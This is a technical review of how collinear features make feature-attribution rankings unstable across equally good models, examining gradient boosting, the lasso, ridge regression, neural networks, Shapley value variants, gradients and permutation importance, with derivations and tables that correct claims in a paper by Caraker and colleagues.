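A bank that uses a single credit model can object that equally good models it doesn't use are irrelevant, because an explanation of why an applicant was rejected has to describe the model that rejected them. Caraker and colleagues reply that instability appears when people retrain, audit or compare models, all of which are routine in regulated settings.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models that perform equally well on held-out data can behave differently once deployed. Caraker and colleagues present their later result as the counterpart of this finding for feature rankings.

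The strongest part of their reply is that retraining a model may change the explanation a customer receives, even if nothing about the customer has changed.

Caraker and colleagues also simulated 50 rounds of retraining at ρ = 0.9, adding 5% noise to the data each time. The Spearman correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.18 by round 31 and was 0.42 in round 50. The noise accumulated, so the later models learned from substantially different data, which weakens this evidence.

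A new version of a model may also belong to a different model class. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a Rashomon set of decision trees with a broader set of near-optimal models from several classes. For one feature, most of the trees had a scaled permutation importance near zero or near one, while many models in the broader set had values between 0.25 and 0.6.

Auditing supports the reply only in part. An auditor with access to the deployed model can compute its attributions directly, without involving a second model. The instability matters if the auditor trains a replica, or if the finding is meant to hold for the model's successors. The objection therefore holds for questions about one particular model, but not for claims about the features themselves, such as "income matters more than debt", because an equally good model might support the opposite claim.

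## How much does the effect depend on the type of model?

When training treats two exchangeable features alike, either one may get the higher attribution score in any type of model, but the size of the gap depends on the type. Caraker and colleagues measure the gap by the attribution ratio, which is the score of the dominant feature in a correlated group divided by the score of another feature in the group. They give a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) for gradient boosting, infinity for the lasso and a value approaching 1 for random forests.

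A large ratio makes a feature that ranks first arbitrarily look clearly more important. But a ratio near 1 does not make the order more reliable, because a ranking does not reflect the size of the difference.

### Gradient boosting and the first split

In boosting, each new tree in the sequence predicts the residuals, the errors that the earlier trees left, and the model adds only a fraction of that prediction, called the learning rate. Caraker and colleagues argue that this sequence produces what they call first-mover bias:

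1. Two features carry nearly the same signal, and a tiny difference leads the first tree to split on x1.
2. The tree removes part of x1's signal from the residuals.
3. Because x2 carries most of the same signal, it now has less left to explain.
4. Later trees therefore favour x1, and its lead grows.

The first three steps of the argument are sound, but the fourth does not follow, because the first split weakens x1 too. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2 + noise, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For simplicity, let each boosting step fit a straight line on one feature instead of a tree, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step chooses the feature with the larger covariance with the residuals.

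At the start, both covariances are 1.9. If the first step picks x1, the model becomes 0.19·x1. The covariance of x2 with the residuals then falls to 1.729, while the covariance of x1 falls to 1.71, so the second step picks x2. After that, each step picks the feature with the smaller coefficient, which keeps the two coefficients close.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting does not concentrate importance when the features have equal effects. Their worked example instead uses the outcome x1 + noise, where x2 has no effect of its own. After one step on x1, the gain from using x1 again is 1/ρ² times the gain from using x2, or about 1.23 times at ρ = 0.9. However, the ratio was already 1/ρ² before the first step, so the advantage of x1 comes from its real effect on the outcome and not from being chosen first.

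They suggest that real boosted trees avoid this balancing for three reasons. Trees split at thresholds instead of fitting lines, a split at the top of a tree affects which splits are useful below it, and random column sampling can exclude one of the features from a tree. These are plausible causes of concentration, but the formula for the ratio doesn't account for any of them.

### Where the formula comes from

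The formula starts from an assumption about how often a model with T trees splits on each of two features. The first-mover's signal counts in full, as 1. The rival's signal counts only as the part that the first-mover cannot predict, x2 − ρ·x1, which has variance 1 − ρ². Dividing T splits in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ² gives

first-mover: T/(2 − ρ²)

rival: (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²).

If each feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits, the ratio is

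[T/(2 − ρ²)] / [(1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²)] = 1/(1 − ρ²).

This is 1.33 at ρ = 0.5 and 10.3 at ρ = 0.95, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

The assumption reduces the rival feature's signal by what the first-mover has already explained, but leaves the first-mover's own signal unchanged. The error is easy to see with exact copies, where a split on x1 removes the same amount of signal from both x1 and x2, so they remain tied at every later split. *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, a thread on a course forum, explains that each feature should receive about half the importance if the software breaks ties at random. The thread reports that scikit-learn's HistGradientBoosting instead always takes the first column it examines, so that column receives all the importance. The ratio for exact copies therefore depends on the rule for breaking ties, not on the residuals.

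Caraker and colleagues also offer a corrected formula, 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that a tree captures. For trees with a single split, they derive α = 2/π. The best place to split a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance σ² is at 0. The feature's average is σ√(2/π) above the split and −σ√(2/π) below it. A tree that predicts these two averages captures (2/π)σ² of the variance, or about 64%.

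With the corrected value α = 2/π, the ratio approaches 1/(1 − 2/π), or about 2.75, rather than growing without limit as originally claimed.

### How well the formula fits boosted trees

Caraker and colleagues tested the formula by counting splits in XGBoost models with 100 trees. They trained the models with 30 seeds per setting on simulated data with 2,000 observations and ten features in two groups of five. The table compares the measured split-count ratios with the two formulas.

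| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Corrected formula, α = 2/π | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.45 | 2.06 | 2.35 |
| One-split trees | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

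At ρ = 0.95, the original formula is nearly five times too high for one-split trees and nearly eight times too high for trees of depth 3. Caraker and colleagues call their quantitative bounds order-of-magnitude predictions, which is generous at this correlation. The corrected formula is much more accurate for one-split trees, at least when ρ is 0.7 or higher. The best-fitting α for these trees is 0.60, slightly below 2/π. The paper attributes most of this gap to the residuals, which are no longer normally distributed after the first round.

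Neither formula describes deeper trees. At depth 6, the ratio is already 1.65 at ρ = 0.3, where both formulas predict about 1.1, and it rises only to 2.03 at ρ = 0.95. Most of the imbalance must therefore come from something other than strong correlation. The paper explains the imbalance at depth 10 by saying that deep trees tend to split repeatedly on the feature they used at the top. Trees of depth 3 can make up to seven splits and spread them over the group, which keeps the ratio near 1.3 at every correlation. The paper recommends depth 3 to people who want stable explanations, but a ratio of 1.3 still ranks one feature above another.

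Two further assumptions fail in these experiments. The derivation treats the choice of feature in each tree as nearly independent of earlier choices, which requires a small learning rate, but the models in the table used a learning rate of 1. The formula also assumes that every split contributes equally to the attributions. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues divided each feature's mean absolute Shapley value by its number of splits. The standard deviation of this quotient was 35% of its mean for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6, so even a correct split count would predict attributions only roughly.

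Attributions from the authors' other simulation also don't match the original formula. If the dominant feature in a group of five had 5.26 times the score of each of the others, as the formula predicts at ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 92% of their mean. In the tuned boosted models at that correlation, it was only 23%.

### Does importance concentrate as the model grows?

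If first-mover bias is at work, adding trees should increase the leading feature's advantage. Caraker and colleagues tested this with a group of five features that had equal effects and a correlation of 0.9. They measured concentration as the largest importance score in the group divided by the sum of all five, so an even split would give 0.2. Over 50 repetitions, concentration rose steadily as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they spread the same total number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the attributions.

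The rise in the single model is more informative than the flat line, because averaging over independent models evens out arbitrary leads whether or not residual fitting caused them. However, adding trees can also increase overfitting. In the same paper's benchmark, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave less reproducible rankings than a tuned model even at ρ = 0, and its predictions were less accurate.

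The result also conflicts with the formula 1/(1 − ρ²), which predicts the same ratio for 100 trees as for 10,000 because the number of trees T cancels out. The experiment still supports the idea that importance concentrates in long boosting sequences.

### Random forests

Each tree in a random forest learns from its own random sample of the data, not from the residuals of earlier trees, so a split in one tree has no influence on the next. If m features in a group are equally likely to win a split and each of the T trees contributes one split, the expected number of splits per feature is T/m, with random deviations of order √T. The relative difference between two features therefore shrinks like 1/√T, and Caraker and colleagues write the ratio as 1 + O(1/√T).

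With two features and 100 trees, each feature gets 50 splits on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A division of 55 to 45 is ordinary and gives a ratio of 1.22. With 10,000 trees, the standard deviation is 50 splits, and an equally ordinary division of 5,050 to 4,950 gives a ratio of 1.02.

The paper calls this result informal, and the result doesn't account for the training data that the trees share. If x1 correlates slightly better with the outcome in that data set, it will be chosen over x2 in more than half of the trees. Adding trees then makes the ratio settle above 1. In a new data set, x2 could have the stronger correlation instead.

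Near-equal scores also make the order unstable. In the simulations with 50 features at ρ = 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that full rankings had an average Spearman correlation across repetitions of 0.978 for random forests and 0.958 for a tuned boosted model. But the overlap among the top five features was only 0.375 for the forests, versus about 0.55 for the boosted model. The forests also predicted much less accurately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training trees independently.

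An even split also lowers each correlated feature's score, as with the redundant features in the Wisconsin data. *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features* describes a random forest that predicts heart attacks from a person's weight and other features. Adding a feature that correlates with weight can make weight look less important.

### Does the lasso keep only one feature?

The lasso does not always select exactly one feature from a correlated group and give the others a coefficient of zero, even when the group has only two features. Caraker and colleagues state that it does, and wrongly conclude that the ratio is infinite at any ρ above 0.

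Let x1 and x2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ, with 0 < ρ < 1, and let each have the same true effect β > 0. With unlimited data, the lasso chooses the coefficients b1 and b2 that minimise half the mean squared error plus λ(|b1| + |b2|). When both coefficients are positive, the minimum satisfies

(β − b1) + ρ(β − b2) = λ

(β − b2) + ρ(β − b1) = λ.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b1 = b2, and substituting that back gives

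b1 = b2 = β − λ/(1 + ρ).

This solution is valid whenever λ is below β(1 + ρ). The lasso then keeps both features and gives them equal coefficients, so the ratio is 1. For example, with β = 1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.19, both coefficients are 0.9. If λ is β(1 + ρ) or more, the lasso drops both features, so no value of λ makes it drop just one.

Tibshirani (1996) introduced the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* and showed that, for two features with positive least-squares coefficients, it subtracts the same amount from each coefficient until the smaller one reaches zero. In his example, with true effects of 6 and 3 and no noise, the lasso estimates follow the same path for correlations from 0 to 0.90. They can shrink to 5 and 2, for instance, and the second feature drops out only when the first estimate has shrunk to 3.

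The lasso drops features arbitrarily when chance separates their least-squares coefficients widely enough. Suppose two features with correlation ρ each have a true effect of 1, and the lasso is fitted to 200 observations with a noise variance of 1 and λ = 0.2. It sets one of the two coefficients to zero in almost no samples at ρ = 0.9, in about 7% at ρ = 0.99 and in about 57% at ρ = 0.999.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, claim more cautiously that when correlations within a group are very high, the lasso usually keeps only one member, chosen arbitrarily. One of their simulations had 50 training observations and three groups of five relevant features, with correlations of about 0.99 within each group, plus 25 irrelevant features. The lasso kept a median of 11 features. Some of these may have been irrelevant, but the count doesn't support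 a strict rule of one feature per group.

Smaller correlations can be enough when data are scarce. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* describes a simulation with few events in which four predictors had pairwise correlations of 0.8 and true coefficients between 0.4 and 0.8. The paper reports that the lasso can select a random subset of the four, which may partly explain why the lasso predicted worse than ridge regression.

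Zou and Hastie prove that if one lasso solution gives exact copies of a feature a certain total weight, every division of that total into nonnegative shares is also a solution. The weight can be split evenly or go entirely to one copy, so the ratio between the copies' weights can take any value. The software determines which solution a user sees.

### Ridge regression and the elastic net

Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients, so an uneven split gets a larger penalty than an even one. Two coefficients of 1 give a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while coefficients of 2 and 0 give 4. Zou and Hastie prove that any strictly convex penalty, such as the ridge penalty, gives exact copies equal coefficients. According to *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies*, each of k copies gets 1/k of the coefficient that a single one would get alone.

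When two features are near-copies, ridge regression keeps the order of their least-squares coefficients, as explained earlier, but narrows the gap between them. Suppose the features have a correlation of 0.99 and a sample yields least-squares coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5.

| Method | Coefficients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.50 and 0.50 | 3.0 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.2 | 1.40 and 0.40 | 3.5 |
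| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 1.00 and 0.91 | 1.1 |

All three methods rank the same feature first, but a reader who sees 1.00 and 0.91 is less likely to conclude that the first feature matters far more.

Zou and Hastie's elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties so that correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. In its basic form, if two features have coefficients of the same sign, those coefficients differ by at most a constant times √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the features and λ₂ is the strength of the ridge penalty. This bound shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. In the simulation with three groups, the elastic net kept a median of 16 features, close to the 15 that were relevant.

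### Neural networks

A neural network starts from random weights, usually drawn from the same distribution for every input, so any feature in a correlated group may begin with an advantage. Whether that advantage lasts depends on training.

The simplest case is a network without hidden layers, which is a linear model trained by gradient descent. If x1 and x2 have equal true effects, each step multiplies the difference between their weights by 1 − η(1 − ρ), where η is the step size and ρ is the correlation between the features. With η = 0.1, 1,000 steps remove almost all of the initial difference at ρ = 0.9, but leave 37% of it at ρ = 0.99 and 90% at ρ = 0.999. With exact copies, the difference never shrinks because both weights receive the same correction at every step. The random initial weights can therefore determine which feature ranks higher if the correlation is high enough or training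 stops early.

No comparable formula exists for networks with hidden layers, where a feature's influence depends on many weights. Caraker and colleagues state only that the ratio depends on the architecture, and that their theorem applies if training makes one feature in each group dominant. They observed many reversals between networks trained on the Wisconsin data, but the size of the ratio cannot be determined from the number of reversals.

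Caraker and colleagues leave it to future work to extend their boosting results to neural networks, and they name two obstacles. Networks probably have a larger set of near-optimal models, so averaging may require more models. Gradient-based attributions also depend on the choice of baseline, which adds variation unrelated to training.

Recent experiments on networks, such as those by Apicella and colleagues, examine stability without estimating a ratio. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) acknowledges that attribution maps for images can vary with the starting weights and the order of the training data. It compares models by correlating their attributions to image regions. These correlations remained largely stable across retrainings of two standard image networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, with different seeds. A summary over regions can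 therefore be reproducible even when the underlying maps vary, but the experiment did not test whether correlated pixels or regions keep their order.

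## Do other Shapley, gradient or permutation methods avoid the problem?

The type of model affects the gap between two collinear features' scores, but either feature may still rank higher. Another possible remedy is to keep the model but change how its features are scored. Most of the debate concerns Shapley values, which depend on how the method fills in the values of features it treats as unknown.

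### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Let S be the set of known features, x_S their values in the case at hand, and X_R the remaining features. The two versions of the Shapley value differ only in the expected prediction v(S):

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].

The marginal version averages over all the values the remaining features take in the data, regardless of the known values. The conditional version averages only over cases that share the known values. If a cell nucleus has a large perimeter, the marginal version fills in its area from nuclei of every size, while the conditional version uses large areas. When the features are independent, the two versions are the same.

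The difference is easy to calculate for two features. Let x1 and x2 be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let f = b1·x1 + b2·x2. Given x1, the expected value of x2 is ρx1, and vice versa. The conditional version therefore has

v(∅) = 0

v({1}) = b1x1 + ρb2x1

v({2}) = b2x2 + ρb1x2

v({1, 2}) = b1x1 + b2x2.

Feature x1 adds v({1}) if it comes first, and v({1, 2}) − v({2}) = b1x1 − ρb1x2 if it comes second. The average of the two is its Shapley value, and x2 gets the mirror image:

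φ1 = b1x1 + ½ρ(b2x1 − b1x2)

φ2 = b2x2 + ½ρ(b1x2 − b2x1).

The marginal values are b1x1 and b2x2. The extra terms in the conditional values cancel when added, so both versions sum to the output.

For the model 2·x1, the marginal Shapley values are 2x1 and 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 0. The conditional values are 2x1 − ρx2 and ρx2, with standard deviations of √(4 − 3ρ²) and ρ. The conditional standard deviations are 1.25 and 0.90 at ρ = 0.9, and both are 1 at ρ = 1. The conditional version narrows the gap between the features by giving credit to x2, which the model does not use. Ranking by mean absolute value gives the same order, because the mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is about 0.8 times its standard deviation.

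### A smaller gap in the same order

For any model of this form, the variances of the two conditional values differ by

Var(φ1) − Var(φ2) = (b1² − b2²)(1 − ρ²).

The two features' marginal values differ by b1² − b2². Their conditional values differ by the same amount multiplied by 1 − ρ², which is positive unless the features are perfectly correlated, so both versions rank the same feature first. If retraining reverses the marginal ranking, it reverses the conditional ranking too.

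The conditional version removes the disagreement only at ρ = 1, where each feature gets half of the combined effect, whatever the individual coefficients are. In the third row of the running example, x1 and its copy each get an attribution of 2 under every model. Because the two features always tie, the ranking is stable but not complete.

Smaller scores also change how the pair compares with other features. Suppose the model is 2·x1 + 1.5·x3, where x3 is independent of the others and has variance 1. Marginal values rank x1 first (2), then x3 (1.5), then x2 (0). At ρ = 0.9, conditional values rank x3 first (1.5), then x1 (1.25), then x2 (0.90). Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that when many features depend on each other, each one's share can become minuscule.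 Informative features then drop below less useful independent ones in the ranking.

### How far do attributions move when the model changes?

Conditional values do not fix the order, but they limit how much the scores can change from one good model to another. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that if two models' predictions differ by at most D on realistic inputs, their conditional expected predictions v(S) also differ by at most D. A Shapley value averages differences between two such expected predictions, so it can change by at most 2D. For marginal values, the guarantee holds only if the models' predictions also differ by at most D on unrealistic inputs, such as a nucleus with a large perimeter and a tiny area.

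Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a similar result for averages. The mean squared change in the conditional Shapley values, summed over all features, is never larger than the mean squared change in the predictions. The models 2·x1 and 2·x2 illustrate the difference at ρ = 0.9:

| Quantity compared between 2·x1 and 2·x2 | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.80 |
| Conditional Shapley values, both features | 0.48 |
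| Marginal Shapley values, both features | 8.00 |

Marginal values have no such limit. The predictions of the model g·(x1 − x2) have a mean square of 2g²(1 − ρ), while the mean squares of its marginal values add up to 2g². The second quantity is 1/(1 − ρ) times the first, a factor that is 100 at ρ = 0.99 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the predictions shrink to zero while the marginal values grow to infinity.

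Lin and colleagues use these results to separate two standards. Weak implementation invariance requires two models to get the same attributions if they agree on every conceivable input. Strong implementation invariance requires this even if they agree only on realistic inputs. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 agree on realistic inputs but not on every conceivable one. Marginal Shapley values give these models different attributions, so they meet only the weak standard, while conditional Shapley values meet both.

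These guarantees concern the size of the scores, and near a tie a tiny change in size can reverse a ranking. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider the models (1 + α)·x1 + (1 − α)·x2 + x3, where x1 and x2 are near-copies and α lies between 0 and 1. The conditional scores hardly depend on α, yet any α above zero puts x1 ahead of x2, and swapping the two coefficients puts x2 ahead. An analyst who reports only the order of the conditional scores therefore loses their stability.

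Conditional values may also be more sensitive to small changes in the input. Lin and colleagues' bound on that sensitivity is larger for conditional values than for marginal ones, and it grows when one feature is nearly a linear combination of the others.

### Which version is right?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's real properties from an algorithm's inputs. A nucleus with a larger perimeter normally has a larger area too, but a programmer can change the perimeter input without changing the area input. To find out how the algorithm responds to one input, one should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they normally do. Averaging the output over those other inputs gives the marginal version of v(S).

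Their main example is a model with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, that are always equal. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. Both inputs are 1 half of the time, and the prediction is then 0.5 above average. Marginal Shapley values attribute all of this difference to x1, but conditional Shapley values give each feature 0.25. A non-zero conditional value is therefore no evidence that the model uses a feature.

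Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make the same objection using the Dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for any feature that cannot affect the model's output. They trained a lasso model to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients from ten features. Seven features had no effect on the model's output, but conditional Shapley values gave them non-zero attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace unknown features with values from a fixed baseline input. For a linear model, this gives feature j an attribution of b_j(x_j − baseline_j), so the scores still depend on whichever coefficients training happened to produce.

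The first argument for conditional values is that marginal values require unrealistic inputs. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* argues that ignoring dependence can give completely wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Conditional values also describe the data rather than the formula fitted to them. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if the outcome is f(X) plus independent noise, the conditional values of f are the same as those of the outcome.

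*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In its study of 25,535 people, a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal values gave body mass index no importance. Conditional values gave it some, because it correlates with features the model used.

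They then compared the two versions on two practical tasks:

- **Loan applications.** Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much more when they followed the marginal ranking.
- **Gene discovery.** They used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a lasso model, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one.

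The loan result follows largely from the design of the test. Chen and colleagues used a logistic regression, in which setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly the feature's marginal value. The gene result is more informative because the correct answer did not come from either method. The lasso may drop a relevant gene in favour of a correlated one, and conditional values return some credit to the dropped gene. They also found that an elastic net spreads the credit by itself, so marginal values suffice.

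The disagreement has continued. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls it potentially unnatural that an unused feature can score as high as a used one, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. The purposes that Chen and colleagues distinguish are a good guide to which scores to compute. But the choice matters little for ranking nearly identical features, because both versions can produce the same arbitrary order.

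### The difficulty of estimating conditional values

Marginal values are easy to estimate because software can fill in the unknown features from randomly chosen rows. Conditional values require the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every set of known features. Ten features have 1,024 such sets, and the 30 features of the Wisconsin data have more than a billion.

If the features are jointly normal, the conditional mean has a formula:

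E[X_R | X_S = x_S] = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),

where μ denotes means, Σ_RS contains the covariances between the unknown and known features, and Σ_SS those among the known features. For two standardised features it reduces to ρx1, as used above. When several known features are collinear, Σ_SS is nearly singular, and small errors in the estimated covariances can have a large effect on the result.

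*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* compares this approach with others, including one that gives more weight to training cases close to the case being explained. In a simulation with three normal features and a linear model, all of these methods beat the standard marginal estimate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But the simulation measured error against the true conditional values, so it doesn't test whether those values are the right target. The weighting method worked very well when conditioning on a few features, but methods that assume a particular form of distribution did better when conditioning on more.

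Sundararajan and Najmi consider a naive estimate that averages predictions over only the training rows that match the known feature values exactly. If every value in the row being explained is unique, any one feature identifies the row. The first feature revealed then gets the whole difference from the average prediction, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. This tie is stable but contains no information about the model. Averaging over similar rows instead avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the rows must be.

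### Can causal knowledge settle the order?

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes Shapley values that account for how features influence each other in the real world. They credit each feature with both its direct effect on the prediction and any effect through other features. An earlier variant, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects.

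Suppose x1 causes x2 and their correlation is 0.9. The next table gives the standard deviations of the attributions in the models 2·x1 and 2·x2, which are equally accurate if x1 and x2 have equal true effects.

| Shapley version | Model 2·x1 (x1; x2) | Model 2·x2 (x1; x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2; 0 | 0; 2 |
| Conditional | 1.25; 0.90 | 0.90; 1.25 |
| Causal | 2; 0 | 0.90; 1.25 |
| Asymmetric | 2; 0 | 1.80; 0.87 |

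Causal values still reverse the order, because the model 2·x2 responds to x1 only through x2. Asymmetric values rank x1 first in both models because they always reveal x1 before x2, which gives x1 credit for everything it predicts about x2. The rankings agree because the analyst supplied a causal direction, much as deliberately favoring one column would produce a stable order.

Knowing the causal structure does not help when two features are correlated only because they share a cause. For example, the size and shape of a nucleus determine both its perimeter and its area. In such cases, changing one feature does not change the other, so causal Shapley values reduce to marginal ones.

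### The impossibility theorem for conditional values

Caraker and colleagues also state a theorem that conditional attributions have the Rashomon property when two features have equal causal effects on the outcome and symmetric positions in the causal graph, the diagram of which variables influence which. By this theorem, a ranking based on those attributions cannot be faithful, stable and complete. The proof applies the swap argument to conditional values.

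This argument works only if at least one model has unequal conditional values, which the two conditions do not guarantee. If the features are exact copies, no such model exists, because knowing either feature gives the same information and the two always tie. The paper excludes this case by assuming that ρ is below 1. The variance formula above then shows that any two-feature linear model whose coefficients differ in absolute size has the unequal conditional values the argument requires.

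According to the paper, conditional Shapley values can rank a pair of collinear features if their causal effects differ enough. In the linear case, this gives them no special advantage over marginal Shapley values, which rank the pair in the same order.

Caraker and colleagues compared what they call marginal and interventional TreeSHAP, a variant of SHAP for tree models. With equal effects, both had disagreement rates of about 44–53% at correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. With effects of 1.5 and 0.5, both rates were zero. They conclude that switching to conditional SHAP gives no advantage at the boundary between stable and unstable rankings. But Chen and colleagues explain that the shap package's interventional mode breaks the dependence between known and unknown features. It therefore computes marginal values, so the experiments did not test the theorem, which is about conditional values.

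Caraker and colleagues warn that this mode "does not exactly implement" conditional SHAP in the sense of Janzing and colleagues. The warning is too weak, and it cites the wrong source, since Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal values.

Besides the conflict already described at ρ = 0.9, the results also conflict at ρ = 0.95. For an effect difference of 1.0, one table gives a disagreement rate of 27% and another gives zero.

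The claim that both modes become stable at the same effect difference is based on 20 models per setting. At a difference of 0.1, the rates were 48% and 34%, which correspond to 7 and 4 of the 20 models ranking the pair against the majority. A gap of three models is too small to show whether one mode is more stable.

### Gradients and the freedom outside the data

Gradients have the same weakness as marginal Shapley values, but more directly. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, adding g·(x1 − x2) to any model leaves its predictions on the data unchanged, because the added term is always zero there. But it adds g to the gradient for x1 and subtracts g from the gradient for x2. Since g can be any number, the data determine only the sum of the two gradients.

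Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. They do not avoid the problem, even if the baseline also has equal values for x1 and x2, so that every point on the path is a realistic input. The slope with respect to x1 alone still describes a step away from the data, in which x1 changes and its copy does not. The added term changes the two attributions by g(x1 − x′1) and −g(x1 − x′1). These changes cancel, so checking that the attributions sum to the output does not reveal them.

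Anders and colleagues (2020) examined this freedom in neural networks. According to Lin and colleagues' summary of their work, the gradients are underdetermined, so a network can be manipulated to give almost any desired explanation. Anders and colleagues got more robust attributions by projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. If two features are exact copies, the data vary only in the direction where both change equally. Projecting a gradient with components b1 and b2 onto that direction replaces both with their average.

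The table shows the results of these methods for three models from the running example. The integrated gradients are for the third row, with the mean as the baseline.

| Model | Added g, starting from 2·x1 | Gradient (x1; x2) | Integrated gradients (x1; x2) | Projected gradient (x1; x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 0 | 2; 0 | 4; 0 | 1; 1 |
| x1 + x2 | −1 | 1; 1 | 2; 2 | 1; 1 |
| 5·x1 − 3·x2 | 3 | 5; −3 | 10; −6 | 1; 1 |

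Projection gives the same answer for every model, but that answer is a tie, as with conditional Shapley values.

When two features are near-copies, with ρ = 0.99 for example, the data vary mostly along their shared direction and slightly in the difference between them. If the analyst treats both directions as real, projection changes nothing and the order can still reverse. If the analyst discards the smaller variation as noise, the two features tie in every linear model, even when their true effects are unequal.

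Other remedies for unstable gradients address a different problem, which is that small changes in the input can change the explanation. Lin and colleagues list several, including weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and averaging the gradient over random perturbations of the input. Averaging has no effect on a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere. Weight decay can help with exact copies, because it favours x1 + x2 among the models with the same predictions, but this again leaves the two features tied.

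### Shuffling or removing a feature

Permutation importance also depends on how a model behaves outside the data. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reports that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) showed it follows the size of the coefficients in linear models with standardised features. If the features have variance 1 and the model's errors do not correlate with x_j, shuffling x_j raises the mean squared error by 2b_j², where b_j is the coefficient of x_j. When x2 is a copy of x1, the models 2·x1, 2·x2 and 5·x1 − 3·x2 are equally accurate, but the importance scores of x1 and x2 are 8 and 0 in the first, 0 and 8 in the second, and 50 and 18 in the third.

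Hooker and colleagues also criticised permutation importance because shuffling forces a model to extrapolate to inputs unlike any it has seen. At ρ = 0.99, the difference between two standardised features has a standard deviation of 0.14, which rises to 1.41 when one of them is shuffled. A difference of more than 0.42 occurs in about 0.3% of real rows but about 76% of shuffled ones. The score therefore depends mainly on predictions that the training data barely constrain, and two models that agree on real cases can get very different scores. On the Wisconsin data, Caraker and colleagues found permutation rankings even less stable than those from TreeSHAP.

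One way to avoid unrealistic inputs is to remove a feature, refit the model without it and measure how much the error rises. This method is often called leave-one-covariate-out. Suppose the outcome is β1·x1 + β2·x2 + noise, the features have variance 1, and the refitted linear model is the best one possible. Removing feature j then raises the mean squared error by

β_j²(1 − ρ²).

When both effects equal 1, removing one feature raises the error by 0.19 at ρ = 0.9 and by about 0.02 at ρ = 0.99. Each feature appears almost worthless because the other can replace it, but removing both would raise the error by 3.8 at ρ = 0.9 and by 3.98 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.9, an independent feature with an effect of only 0.5 would score 0.25 and rank above both.

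These scores describe what a feature adds to the available data, so they need not match how a particular model uses it. When two features have equal effects, their ideal scores tie, but their scores in a finite sample usually differ. If an analyst standardises two features and fits them by least squares, removing feature j raises the training mean squared error by b_j²(1 − r²), where b_j is its estimated coefficient and r is the sample correlation. The feature with the larger absolute coefficient therefore ranks first again, and a new sample reverses this ranking exactly as often as it reverses the order of the absolute coefficients.

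## What do other impossibility theorems about attribution prove?

The collinearity theorem compares rankings across models. Most other impossibility theorems about attribution concern what attributions reveal about a single fixed model, so they apply even if nobody retrains it.

### Do attributions show how a model behaves near an input?

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that inferring a feature's effect on the output from its attribution can be no better than guessing. People often make such inferences, taking a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero to mean that the feature makes no difference. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that found Shapley values near zero for certain eligibility criteria and concluded that those criteria had no effect on its measure of patient survival.

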